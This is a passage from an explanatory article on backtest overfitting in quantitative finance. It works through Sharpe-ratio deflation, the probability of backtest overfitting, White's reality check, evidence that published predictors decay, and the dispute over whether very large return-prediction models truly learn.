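If a strategy has no skill, its annual Sharpe ratio measured over y years varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√y. Bailey and colleagues give an approximation for the best of N independent trials of this kind, in standard errors above zero:

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ)Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γZ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For N = 100, the two values of Z⁻¹ are 2.33 and 2.68, so the expected best is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.53. With five years of data, one standard error is 1/√5 = 0.447, so the best of 100 worthless trials has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of 1.13, three times the long-run ratio of the US share market.

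The table shows the result for other numbers of trials. The last column applies the formula to the 43 trading days of the 2020 recession.

| Independent trials | Standard errors above zero | Annual Sharpe ratio over five years | Annual Sharpe ratio over 43 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 7.9 |

Results for a single recession are therefore very easy to inflate by trying many networks. A researcher who tries only ten worthless networks can expect the best one to have an annualised Sharpe ratio of almost 4 in the 2020 recession.

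Bailey and colleagues also solve the formula for the minimum backtest length. To keep the expected best Sharpe ratio among N worthless trials at or below 1, the backtest must last at least E[max]² years, which is 6.4 years for 100 trials. With five years of data, the limit is 45 trials. They describe this length as necessary but not sufficient, since a longer backtest can still be overfit.

### Counting the trials in a network study

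Building a neural network involves many choices, and every combination of them that a researcher compares on the test data is a trial.

| Choice | Options | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, LSTM or GRU | 3 | 3 |
| Number of hidden units | 3 | 9 |
| Length of input window | 3 | 27 |
| Set of inputs | 4 | 108 |
| Random starting weights | 5 | 540 |
| Epoch at which training stops | 10 | 5,400 |

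If all 5,400 trials were independent, the best would have an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.66 over five years. But they are far from independent, because two LSTMs that differ only in their starting weights make similar forecasts. If every pair of trials has a correlation of ρ, the expected Sharpe ratio of the best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.74, about the same as for 13 independent trials. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns a set of series contains.

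Wang and colleagues chose layer widths and window lengths on validation data, so those choices don't count as trials on the test data, but the extra inputs they tried on the same seven recessions do. If they had reported only the most successful input, its result would have needed a correction for the number tried.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

A researcher who has kept the results of every trial can check whether picking the winner on one part of the data leads to good results on another. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, propose the following procedure:

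1. Put the daily profits of all N trials in a table, with one row per day and one column per trial.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, keeping the days within each block in order.
3. Use half of the blocks as in-sample data and the other half as out-of-sample data. Repeat this for every possible choice of half the blocks.
4. In each split, find the trial with the highest in-sample Sharpe ratio and rank it among all the trials on the out-of-sample blocks.
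5. Count the share of splits in which this winner ranks below the out-of-sample median. This share is the probability of backtest overfitting.

Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks for most purposes, which gives 12,870 splits. (The paper misprints this as 12,780.) With four years of daily data, each block is one quarter long.

"In-sample" here means the data used to pick the winner, not the data used to fit a network's weights. The procedure never retrains the networks, so a researcher testing recurrent networks should fill the table with profits from a walk-forward test.

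### A toy case with four blocks

Suppose a researcher has tested four networks over four blocks of time, and the market crashed in block B. The table shows each network's profit in each block, used here instead of the Sharpe ratio to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Network | Block A | Block B (crash) | Block C | Block D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
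| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Four blocks give six splits.

| In-sample blocks | Winner (profit) | Out-of-sample blocks | Winner's profit there | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Network 1 (6) | C, D | −2 | 4th |
| A, C | Network 2 (6) | B, D | −3 | 4th |
| A, D | Network 2 (4) | B, C | −1 | 4th |
| B, C | Network 1 (5) | A, D | −1 | 3rd |
| B, D | Network 1 (5) | A, C | −1 | 3rd |
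| C, D | Network 3 (3) | A, B | 2 | 2nd |

The winner ranks third or fourth in five of the six splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 5/6, or 83%.

Yet a researcher who used all four blocks would choose network 3, which has the highest total and ranks first or second in every half of the data. The procedure measures the reliability of a choice made with half of the history, and a choice made with all of it can be more reliable. Bailey and colleagues therefore advise using twice as much data in this test as in the original choice.

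The crash causes most of the poor out-of-sample results in this example. Network 1 ranks first whenever block B, which contains the crash, is in-sample, then does poorly out-of-sample because the crash can't be in both samples. Network 1 may have been lucky in the crash, or it may be good at crashes and poor at everything else. The 83% would be the same in either case, so this method can't distinguish overfitting from a difference between regimes when the history contains only one recession.

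### How to read the number

In one case that Bailey and colleagues describe, the selected strategies had in-sample Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3, but 78% of them lost money out of sample, and the probability of overfitting was 74%. In a second case, which used a real investment strategy, only about 3% lost money and about 4% fell below the median.

They also simulated 99 worthless trials and one good one, each with about four years of history. When the good trial had a Sharpe ratio of 1, the probability of overfitting was between 70% and 80%. Doubling the history lowered it to between 40% and 50%. With a Sharpe ratio of 2 and the original history, it was between 10% and 20%.

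These figures are probably too high for real data. To simulate worthless trials, Bailey and colleagues adjusted each series so that its average over the whole history was exactly zero. A series that gains in one half must then lose the same amount in the other, so a worthless winner always ends up below the median. In real trials without skill, the two halves are unrelated, and the winner falls below the median about half of the time. A search among worthless networks would therefore score about 50% on average, and the 70–80% in the simulation would probably drop below 50%.

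The same adjustment matters for a stronger claim in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, that a good overfit backtest predicts losses. In a simulation of 1,000 plain random walks, the selected strategies had in-sample Sharpe ratios of 1.2 to 2.6 and later ones between −1.5 and 1.5, centred on zero. The later ratios were centred below zero only when Bailey and colleagues recentred the series or made cumulative profits drift back towards a fixed level. Before trading costs, whether overfitting leads to losses or just to returns near zero therefore depends on whether real profits reverse in this way. Trading costs would turn a zero return into a loss.

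A low probability of overfitting does not prove skill either. All the splits reuse one history, so a network that was lucky in most of its blocks will win often and rank well each time. The result also depends on which trials the researcher includes. Leaving out failures biases the ranks, and adding hopeless trials makes the winner look better than it is. If all the trials are equally good, the winner will often rank below the median, even though any of them would be a good choice. Bailey and colleagues warn against using the probability to search for a strategy, because the search would then overfit the probability itself.

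### The objection that blocks ignore time order

In most splits, some of the blocks used to pick the winner come after some of those used to test it. With 16 blocks, only one of the 12,870 splits uses the first half of the history to pick the winner and the second to test it, as an investor would have to.

Splitting the data without regard to time order can hide a gradual change. Suppose one network earns 5, 4, 1 and 0 in four successive blocks as traders exploit its pattern, while another earns a steady 1.5 per block. There are six ways to use two blocks in-sample and the other two out of sample. The fading network wins both in-sample and out of sample in four of them, so the estimated probability of overfitting is only 33%. But when the first two blocks are used to choose a network and the last two to test it, the fading network is chosen and then earns 1, while the steady one earns 3.

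Bailey and colleagues reply that equal halves make the two Sharpe ratios equally precise, and that keeping blocks whole preserves patterns within them. Using every combination also avoids relying on one arbitrary split. This is a fair defence if the aim is to learn how much of a ranking is noise, but it doesn't address regime shift, so a researcher should report the results of the chronological split separately. Bailey and colleagues accept that the method cannot detect a structural break outside the data.

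### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio needs only the returns of the chosen strategy and a summary of the other trials. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, designed it to correct for selection and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution:

DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4))

SR₀ = √V × E[max]

SR is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per period (not annualised), and T is the number of returns. SR₀ is the highest Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone among N trials, and V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials. Φ converts the result into a probability. The skewness, g₃, is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis, g₄, is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common.

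*The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives an example of how skewness and kurtosis affect the result. A fund has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.458 over two years, or 1.59 annualised. If its returns were normal and SR₀ were zero, the formula would give 98.2%. With the fund's actual skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2, it gives 91.3%, below the usual 95% standard. If the fund were also the best of ten independent trials whose ratios differed only by luck, SR₀ would be about 0.33 and the result would fall to 65%.

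If a network is the best of 100 independent trials on five years of data, an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 79%, assuming normally distributed returns. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 from a single trial gives more than 99.9%. The best of 100 would need an annual ratio of about 1.9 to reach 95%.

The formula for SR₀ assumes independent trials, so it's too strict if a researcher counts 5,400 nearly identical networks as separate trials. The formula also needs a value for V. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which tests trading strategies that a language model discovers, uses the variance of the recorded trials, leaving out planted trials with extreme results. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) uses the theoretical variance of a single estimate, because most of its recorded trials have no Sharpe ratio.

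The correction for non-normal returns works even if volatility changes over time and returns are correlated, but it requires the process that generates the returns to be stationary. A strategy tested only in an expansion can therefore have a deflated Sharpe ratio of 99% and still fail in the next recession.

The result is also not the probability that a strategy has skill. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list confusing the two among five common errors. Suppose one strategy in 20 has skill, and a test passes 80% of those with skill and 5% of those without. Out of 1,000 strategies, 40 with skill and about 48 without would pass, so fewer than half of those that pass have skill.

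### White's reality check

White's test checks whether the best of many trials really beats a benchmark. The researcher calculates each trial's average daily advantage over the benchmark and notes the largest. A computer then builds thousands of artificial histories by drawing runs of consecutive days at random from the real one, using the same days for every trial. In each artificial history, the researcher subtracts each trial's original average from its new one, which simulates a world where no trial has an advantage, and notes the largest difference. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which this difference is at least as large as the largest original average.

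Because every trial uses the same resampled days, the test accounts for the correlation between trials. Adding thousands of near-copies of one LSTM therefore barely raises the threshold for significance. This is a practical advantage over the deflated Sharpe ratio, which requires an estimate of the number of independent trials.

A reader's comment on NM DEV's *On White's 2000 Reality Check* (2011) points out a known weakness of the test, which is that adding poor trials can make it harder for a good one to pass. Subtracting a poor trial's average leaves its noise, which can produce the largest figure in an artificial history. Peter Hansen published a modified test in 2005 to address this. Poor trials have the opposite effect on the probability of backtest overfitting, where they make the best trial look better.

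The reality check also assumes that the market's behaviour is stable. Its artificial histories contain only days that occurred, so they can't represent a new kind of recession. Sullivan, Timmermann and White, in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, applied the test to 100 years of daily data on the Dow Jones index. They added many trading rules to the 26 from an earlier study so that they could judge the best rule against the whole set it came from. Passing the test makes luck an unlikely explanation for a rule's past profits, but the rule can still stop working.

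### Trials that nobody reported

All three methods require a full record of the trials, which published papers almost never provide. Researchers may forget early experiments, and journals seldom publish failed ones. If 20 teams each test one network and only the successful team publishes, its result is as biased as the best of 20 networks tested by a single team.

One remedy is to have software count the trials. The system in *What survives honest evaluation?* logs every refinement that produces a backtest. To estimate the probability of backtest overfitting, however, Bailey and colleagues would count only the final result of a guided search, not the steps that led to it. Even with a complete record, the count therefore depends on a convention about which trials to include. No record covers what other researchers tried on the same data.

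A rough count of trials is often good enough, because the expected best grows slowly with the number of trials. With five years of data, going from 100 to 1,000 independent trials raises it only from 1.13 to 1.46. A reader can calculate how many trials would explain a result by luck. Bailey and colleagues give √(2 ln N) as an upper limit on E[max]. Fischer and Krauss's LSTM had an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.3 after costs over nearly 23 years, which is about 11 standard errors above zero. The expected best of N worthless trials could reach that level only if N exceeded 10²⁵. Selection alone therefore can't explain their result, although hindsight in the design or unrealistic closing prices still could.

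### Published predictors after publication

Data that arrive after a study ends can't have influenced it. If performance declines on those data, the cause may be overfitting, competition from other traders or a change in market regime.

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2013) tracked 82 company characteristics that academic studies had linked to later share returns. Between the end of a study's data and its publication, returns were about 10% lower than in the original study, a decline not significantly different from zero. After publication, they were about 35% lower. The final version, published in 2016, covers 97 predictors and reports larger declines of 26% before publication and 58% after.

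The first decline measures overfitting and selection, since few traders knew of a predictor before its publication. It may overstate both, because some traders could have acted on early drafts. The further decline after publication, 25 percentage points in the draft and 32 in the final version, suggests competition from traders who had learned of the predictor. Fischer and Krauss offer the same explanation for the fading profits of their LSTM after 2010.

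A single regime shift can't easily explain this pattern, because the original studies ended in different years. But trading became cheaper and faster over the same decades, which could have weakened many of the predictors even if the studies had never been published.

These are mostly simple predictors with long histories, so they were less prone to overfitting than a recurrent network with thousands of weights. The first decline is therefore a poor estimate of the decline to expect from a network.

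### Strategies that banks sold

In *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016) examined rule-based strategies that investment banks had marketed to clients. They started with about 3,000 strategies and kept the 215 unique ones that had enough data, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). The average backtest covered 10.7 years. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live use between 2005 and 2015. The median decline in Sharpe ratio was 73%.

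Harvey (2013) describes a common rule of thumb that halves a backtested Sharpe ratio, and proposes basing the reduction on the number of tests instead. For the typical strategy in this sample, halving the ratio would not have reduced it enough.

Selection could account for the whole decline. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over 10.7 years is about 0.31, so a decline of 0.89 is 2.9 standard errors. The best of roughly 300 independent trials would be expected to beat the average by that much by chance, and a bank could easily run that many.

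Fitting a single strategy can also inflate its Sharpe ratio, without any selection among trials. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) studies this effect when one linear model is fitted and evaluated on the same data. In its case study, a strategy with a ten-year backtest is expected to keep only 30% of its Sharpe ratio on new data. The loss is larger for more complex strategies and smaller for longer backtests. A walk-forward test would avoid this particular loss.

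Suhonen and colleagues found that the decline was related to a strategy's complexity. This points towards overfitting, because a complex strategy has more settings to tune. Competition or a regime shift would also have affected simple strategies, but neither can be ruled out as a partial cause, because the live years include the 2008–09 crisis and many banks were selling similar products.

*Alternative Beta Live*, a follow-up by two of the same researchers, reports seemingly better results. According to LeCompte, its 349 strategies from 17 banks had a Sharpe ratio of 0.88 from 2008 to 2017, with an average excess return of 0.80% a year. Those figures imply a volatility of only 0.9% a year, so they probably describe a mixture of many strategies whose risks partly cancelled out, rather than a typical one. The strategies that traded shares had a ratio of just 0.21.

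### 888 algorithms on one platform

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) used a larger sample of 888 trading algorithms that users had written and backtested on Quantopian, an online platform. It also had a record of how often people had tested their ideas. The backtests covered 2010 to 2015, and the later data ran from June 2015 to February 2016. LeCompte, in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, reports that single measures of backtest performance explained only 1–2% of the variation in later performance. For annual returns, the correlation between backtest and later performance was negative.

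Much of that weakness comes from the short test, because an annualised Sharpe ratio estimated from nine months of returns has a standard error of about 1.15. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the backtests lasted five years with no overfitting, backtested ratios would explain only about 9% of the variation in later ones. The actual figure of 1–2% is lower, but by less than it first seems.

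Algorithms that had been backtested more often showed a larger gap between backtest and later performance, which is the clearest evidence of overfitting. Neither competition nor a regime shift would readily produce that relation. The evidence is observational, though, and people may have kept testing ideas that were weak to begin with.

Competition is unlikely to have caused a general decline within nine months. A regime shift is harder to exclude because all 888 algorithms were tested on the same few months of market data. The negative correlation for annual returns, for example, could mean that the patterns that had been most profitable up to 2015 happened to reverse that winter.

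### Live forecasts

Teams in a live competition can't tune a model on the test data. In the M6 competition, which ran for a year from March 2022, teams submitted forecasts and investment decisions for 100 assets before the outcomes were known. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports that teams had trouble forecasting the relative performance of the assets and found it very hard to beat the market consistently. Teams' investments had little connection to their forecasts, so good forecasters didn't necessarily earn good returns. Combining many teams' forecasts did add value.

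M6 doesn't compare results with earlier backtests, so it can't show how much any team's performance had declined or why. Overfitting, competition and the falling markets of 2022 could all have contributed to poor results. Singling out the winner also reintroduces selection bias. If 100 teams without skill had competed independently for one year, the best would have had an expected annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5.

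Researchers can apply the same discipline to a single model by fixing it in public before the test data exist. Bailey and colleagues praise David Leinweber and a co-author, Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and said they would publish its results on new data six months later. More recently, *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* used 139 test days to evaluate strategies registered in advance, but still deflated their Sharpe ratios for all 545 trials in the project's record. The resulting threshold for one strategy was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualised, and no strategy came close.

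That threshold is strict for a registered strategy, because registration prevents a researcher from choosing the best strategy after seeing the results. But even if treated as a single trial, a strategy would have needed an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.2 to be significant at the 5% level over 139 days. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the strategies had modest skill, and no evidence about whether overfitting, competition or a change in the market caused it.

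Live tests of realistic strategies take much longer. López de Prado calculates that a measured annual Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about 2.7 years of daily returns to be significantly above zero, and a ratio of 0.5 needs 10.8 years. These figures assume a single trial and normally distributed returns. A recurrent network left unchanged from today could pass such a test without going through a recession, since the average US expansion after 1945 lasted more than five years.

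## Whether very large models overfit market data

A model with more weights than observations can fit its training data perfectly, including the noise, so statisticians have long expected such models to fail on new data. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022) quotes Box and Jenkins's advice, from their classic textbook, to use the fewest parameters that adequately represent the data. Many recurrent networks are built without following this advice, including Wang and colleagues' LSTMs, which had far more weights than training days.

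In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue that models with far more parameters than observations forecast the US market better than small models do. Several critics accept the underlying statistical theory but dispute that the market results support this claim.

### Why error can fall again

The earlier overfitting formula, in which coefficient errors add about σ²k/m to the error on new data, holds only when a regression has few coefficients. As the number of features, P, approaches the number of observations, T, the coefficients become very unstable. When P exceeds T, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, and "ridgeless" regression uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. Adding more features spreads the fit across more coefficients, so each can be smaller, and the forecasts become stable again.

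For uncorrelated features, noise in the training data adds approximately σ²P/(T − P) to the squared error when P is below T, and σ²T/(P − T) when P is above T.

| Features per observation | Added error (multiples of σ²) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

Statisticians call this pattern double descent. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, found it in forecasts of US market returns, so having more parameters than observations does not by itself ruin a forecast.

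But the error falls partly because the model forecasts less and less. With P above T, ridgeless regression recovers only about T/P of the signal, and its forecasts shrink towards a constant. If B is the variance of the predictable part of returns, the expected squared error above the unavoidable noise is

B(1 − T/P) + σ²T/(P − T)

(Guo and colleagues print the fraction in the first term upside down.) Always forecasting the true average return gives an excess error of B. Ridgeless regression can beat that only if B is larger than σ², so more than half the variation in returns must be predictable. According to *Is sophistication a panacea?*, the R² of return forecasts rarely exceeds 5%.

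Ridge regression restrains the coefficients further by minimising

average squared error + z × (sum of squared coefficients)

Ridge regression uses a penalty, z, and a higher z gives smaller coefficients. *Is sophistication a panacea?* cites a result by Shen and Xiu that, when signals are weak, ridge regression with many features beats a forecast of zero only if z does not vanish.

### Twelve months of data and 12,000 features

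Kelly and colleagues assume that nobody knows the true function linking economic predictors to returns. A small model approximates it badly, while a large one can come closer. They prove that if useful information is spread evenly enough among the features and the penalty is optimal, the expected R² and Sharpe ratio both rise with the number of features.

They tested this on monthly US market returns from 1926 to 2020, using 15 predictors: 14 from Goyal and Welch's data set and the previous month's return. The figures here come from the 2022 working paper, in which Kelly and colleagues turn the predictors into random features. A computer draws a list of 15 random weights, ω, adds up the predictors with those weights and applies two wave functions:

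sin(2 × ω·x) and cos(2 × ω·x)

Here x is the list of predictors, and 6,000 draws give 12,000 features. A ridge regression then fits one coefficient to each feature, using only the previous 12, 60 or 120 months of data. The simulated investor holds a position in the market proportional to the forecast. Kelly and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 sets of random weights and averaged the results.

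With 12-month windows, the annual Sharpe ratio generally exceeded 0.4 for the largest models. The information ratio, the Sharpe ratio of the return that a fixed market holding doesn't explain, was about 0.3, with t-statistics of 2.6 to 2.9. By contrast, a linear ridgeless regression on the 15 raw predictors had an R² of −9,764% and a Sharpe ratio of −0.11.

Most of the random-feature models also had a negative R². Kelly and colleagues reply that R² is a poor guide to profit, because multiplying correctly scaled forecasts by ten makes R² much worse but leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged.

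Their introduction describes a Sharpe ratio of about 0.47 as an improvement over holding the market, but a later footnote gives 0.47 as the strategy's own ratio. Guo and colleagues put the market's ratio at 0.51 for 1931–2020, so the strategy alone did no better than buying and holding. Combining it with the market in the best proportions would have raised the ratio to √(0.51² + 0.3²), or 0.59, but an investor could have known those proportions only afterwards.

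Kelly and colleagues also report that the strategy cut its market position before 14 of 15 recessions. In a 2021 version of the paper, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou attributed the gains largely to a "remarkable ability to predict recessions". One of the 15 must be the recession that began in August 1929, before the first forecast, so the record is at best 13 of 14. The count also leaves out the times when the strategy sold and no recession followed.

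### How the model becomes a momentum rule

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, reproduces the profits but argues that the model did not learn them from its training data. His argument starts with the algebra of ridgeless regression. When there are more features than observations, the forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training window:

forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

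The weights depend on how similar the predictors are now to what they were in each training month, and not on the returns. With thousands of random features, the similarity between the current predictors, x, and those of an earlier month, x′, is approximately

exp(−2 × squared distance between x and x′)

Most of the predictors, such as the dividend yield, change slowly, so the most similar month in a 12-month window is usually the latest. The latest returns therefore get the most weight, which makes the forecast a momentum rule: it predicts that recent gains or losses will continue.

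The weights also shrink when the predictors are volatile, so the strategy takes smaller positions in turbulent periods. For example, squared distances of 0.1 for last month and 1 for a year ago give similarities of 0.82 and 0.14. If the predictors become twice as volatile, the squared distances quadruple and the similarities fall to 0.45 and 0.0003. The full formula also adjusts for similarity among the training months.

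One step of the argument is empirical. Kelly and colleagues rescale each feature within the training window, and Fallahgoul (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, proves that this changes the similarity formula. Nagel has no exact formula for the rescaled features, so he shifts the original one by a constant. He finds that the resulting forecasts have a correlation of 0.93 with those of the random-feature model.

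He then replaces the 12,000 features with a rule that fits on one line:

forecast = (0.05 ÷ v) × (12r₁ + 11r₂ + … + 1r₁₂) ÷ 78

Here r₁ is the latest monthly return, r₁₂ is the oldest, and v is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the window. This rule had an information ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the random-feature model. After Nagel controlled for the rule's returns, the model's excess return fell by about two-thirds and its t-statistic fell from 2.4 to 0.9. The remaining third is not significantly different from zero, but it could reflect some skill.

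The same rule also reduces its position before recessions. Nagel attributes this to rising predictor volatility, which shrinks the weights whether or not volatility has ever been a useful warning.

### Tests on altered data

If the model learns from returns, its behaviour should change when the returns change. Nagel added an artificial component to the market's returns that made gains tend to reverse. The model still traded on momentum, and its information ratio was −0.19. That result falls just short of significance (t-statistic −1.8), but the model showed no sign of having learned to trade on reversals.

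In the artificial component, each month's value had a correlation of −0.15 with the previous month's value and −0.19 with the value two months earlier. A correlation measured over 12 months has a standard error of about 0.29, so no method could have learned these correlations reliably from one window.

Nagel also altered the predictors by randomly flipping the signs of their monthly surprises. This removes most of the information about direction but keeps the predictors' persistence and volatility. The information ratio fell only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23.

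Kelly and Malamud had run a similar test with artificial predictors whose volatility was constant. According to Nagel, this removes the volatility timing along with the predictors' information, so a drop in performance doesn't show that the model had been learning. His own test doesn't rule out that the timing of predictor volatility itself helps to forecast returns. But a model with a 12-month memory could hardly have discovered such a relation, which would show up only over many rises and falls in volatility.

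### What the other critics dispute

Jonathan Berk questions whether anyone could have earned the reported Sharpe ratios. As Nagel summarises the objection, the ratios are averages over 1,000 random draws, and an average of ratios is not the return of any portfolio. But an investor could average the forecasts instead, and Nagel finds that the method of averaging hardly matters for the largest models.

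Averaging forecasts matters more for small models than for large ones. Daniel Buncic shows that the advantage of larger models disappears if one averages the forecasts before measuring performance. According to Nagel, Kelly and Malamud reply that averaging many small models creates one large model. A thousand models with two random features each do use 2,000 features in total. If one accepts that reply, the size of a single model is a poor measure of complexity, and a researcher has to count the features in the whole ensemble.

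Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi challenge the assumption that the predictors are accurate. They show that measurement errors in the predictors can limit the benefit of model complexity.

Guo and colleagues question whether the models are complex at all. They measure complexity by effective degrees of freedom, the number of unpenalised parameters that would give a model the same flexibility as its penalised ones. With 12 training months, this number can't exceed 12, however many features there are. When they chose the penalty by validation, the median was 2.49, so 12,000 coefficients had about as much freedom as two or three unpenalised ones.

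They also added an intercept, which Kelly and colleagues had left out. Since the penalty doesn't apply to the intercept, a very large penalty reduces the forecast to the average return of the last 12 months. Elmore and Strauss (2025), in *Is Complexity Virtuous?*, report a correlation of 97.5% between that average and heavily penalised forecasts. The correlation follows almost directly from the algebra, so it provides little evidence about whether returns are predictable.

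A more informative test replaced the features in each window with a block from a random time in history. About two-thirds of the models with scrambled features had a higher Sharpe ratio than the model with the real ones, so the information in the real features did not measurably improve performance.

Guo and colleagues conclude that standard predictors have no true forecasting power. Their 12-month results don't justify that conclusion, because a method that cannot learn much from 12 months of data would also miss a real signal. Validation chose the largest possible penalty in 48% of months, but this adds little support. They validated on a single month each time, and with so little data the choice between the largest penalty and a smaller one is close to random.

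Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, respond that the recent challenges have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from effective complexity, and discuss how large models learn in small samples. The distinction helps defend the theorem, which concerns well-regularised models, but it doesn't show that the market profits came from learning.

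### How much a year of data can teach

Nagel also calculates the best Sharpe ratio that ridgeless regression could achieve if the true relation really did involve thousands of features. When P is much larger than T, his formula simplifies to

monthly Sharpe ratio ≈ R² × √(T/P)

Here R² is the share of the variation in returns that someone who knew the true coefficients could predict. In the example Kelly and colleagues use for their theory, it is about 17%, which is very generous. With T = 12 and P = 12,000, the attainable Sharpe ratio is only 0.005 a month, or about 0.02 a year. Even if returns contained no noise, the ratio would be about 0.1 a year, a third of the information ratio they report.

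Fallahgoul uses information theory to examine the same premise, deriving lower bounds that identify when reliable learning is possible. According to Nagel's summary, these bounds rule out learning a complex relation from samples as small as those in the experiment.

Nagel's formula assumes that the features are uncorrelated and equally important. Features built from 15 slow-moving predictors are highly correlated, so the useful signal might lie in a few directions that are easier to learn. But then a much smaller model could learn them too, and there would be less reason to use thousands of features.

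### An out-of-sample success that ended

The random-feature strategy trained only on past months, so its forecasts were out of sample. The table shows annual Sharpe ratios for the version with an intercept, which Guo and colleagues tested using 12-month windows.

| Strategy | 1931–74 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Position set by the 12-month average return | 0.52 | 0.35 |
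| Ridgeless model with 12,000 features | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The t-statistic of the model's excess return over the market fell from 3.6 in the first period to 1.0 after 1975. A researcher in 1974 could have cited 44 years of successful forecasts as evidence that the model extracted signals from economic data, even though a 12-month average would have done nearly as well.

The two explanations imply different responses to a regime shift. A model that learns from recent data might adapt when momentum stops being profitable, while one with a built-in momentum rule will keep following it. Kelly and colleagues retrained their model every month on only the latest year of data, yet its profits faded along with those of the simple average.

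An out-of-sample test can show that a network failed more reliably than it can explain why one succeeded. A network that loses to its benchmark over a long test was of no use in those years, however it worked. One that beats its benchmark may have learned a lasting relation, or it may resemble a simple rule that happened to suit the period. Comparing the network with such rules, or retraining it on altered data as Nagel did, can help distinguish these cases.

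### What carries over to recurrent networks

Kelly and colleagues describe their model as a two-layer neural network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training changes only the second layer. Training an LSTM adjusts all its weights, which means the returns in the training data also influence which past windows count as similar. Nagel's derivation relies on fixed features and therefore does not apply directly to an LSTM.

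Fischer and Krauss's LSTM relied on short-term reversal, the opposite of the momentum rule built into the random-feature model. It also had far more training windows than weights, so it was not heavily parameterised in Kelly and colleagues' sense. Babiak and Baruník's monthly LSTM is much closer to the disputed case, because it had far more weights than training months and may follow a similar momentum rule.

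Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that stopping a network's training early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, and that very wide networks behave like similarity-weighted averages. It is unclear how closely these findings describe market LSTMs with 25 to 128 units per layer.

The forecast target also affects whether heavy regularisation is safe. A heavily regularised model falls back on the average of its training target. That average is a sensible forecast for returns and hard to beat, but for price levels it is the average price of the training years, which may be thousands of points from today's. The argument that large models can be harmless therefore offers little support for training a network on raw index levels.

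### What networks learn from simulated returns

A researcher who simulates returns knows which patterns a model could learn from them. Berger (2025), in *Deep Learning and Econometric Time Series Analysis*, generated 1,280 daily returns from a standard statistical model in which each return depends linearly on the previous return and the previous random shock (an ARMA model), and volatility comes in clusters (a GARCH model). The coefficient on the previous return was 0.8, far larger than in real daily returns. He used the first 1,024 days to train and validate plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, and the last 256 to test them.

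With the settings Berger lists, the returns have a standard deviation of about 0.40, and their unpredictable part has a standard deviation of about 0.22. Always forecasting the average return would therefore give an error near 0.40, while a good forecast should have an error near 0.22.

| Network | Error on training data | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, one layer | 0.230 | 0.253 |
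| LSTM, one layer | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| GRU, one layer | 0.309 | 0.310 |
| LSTM, four layers | 0.207 | 0.393 |

The four-layer LSTM overfitted. Its training error was below the noise level, so it must have memorised some of the noise, and on new data it did little better than a forecast of the average. The one-layer LSTM didn't overfit, since its errors on training and new data were almost equal, but it missed much of a simple linear pattern. Its errors were still correlated from day to day, while the plain network's were not.

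Berger found the same ranking in 14 variations of the simulation. (Two of them have identical settings but errors that differ by a factor of three, so the table of variations probably contains a mistake.)

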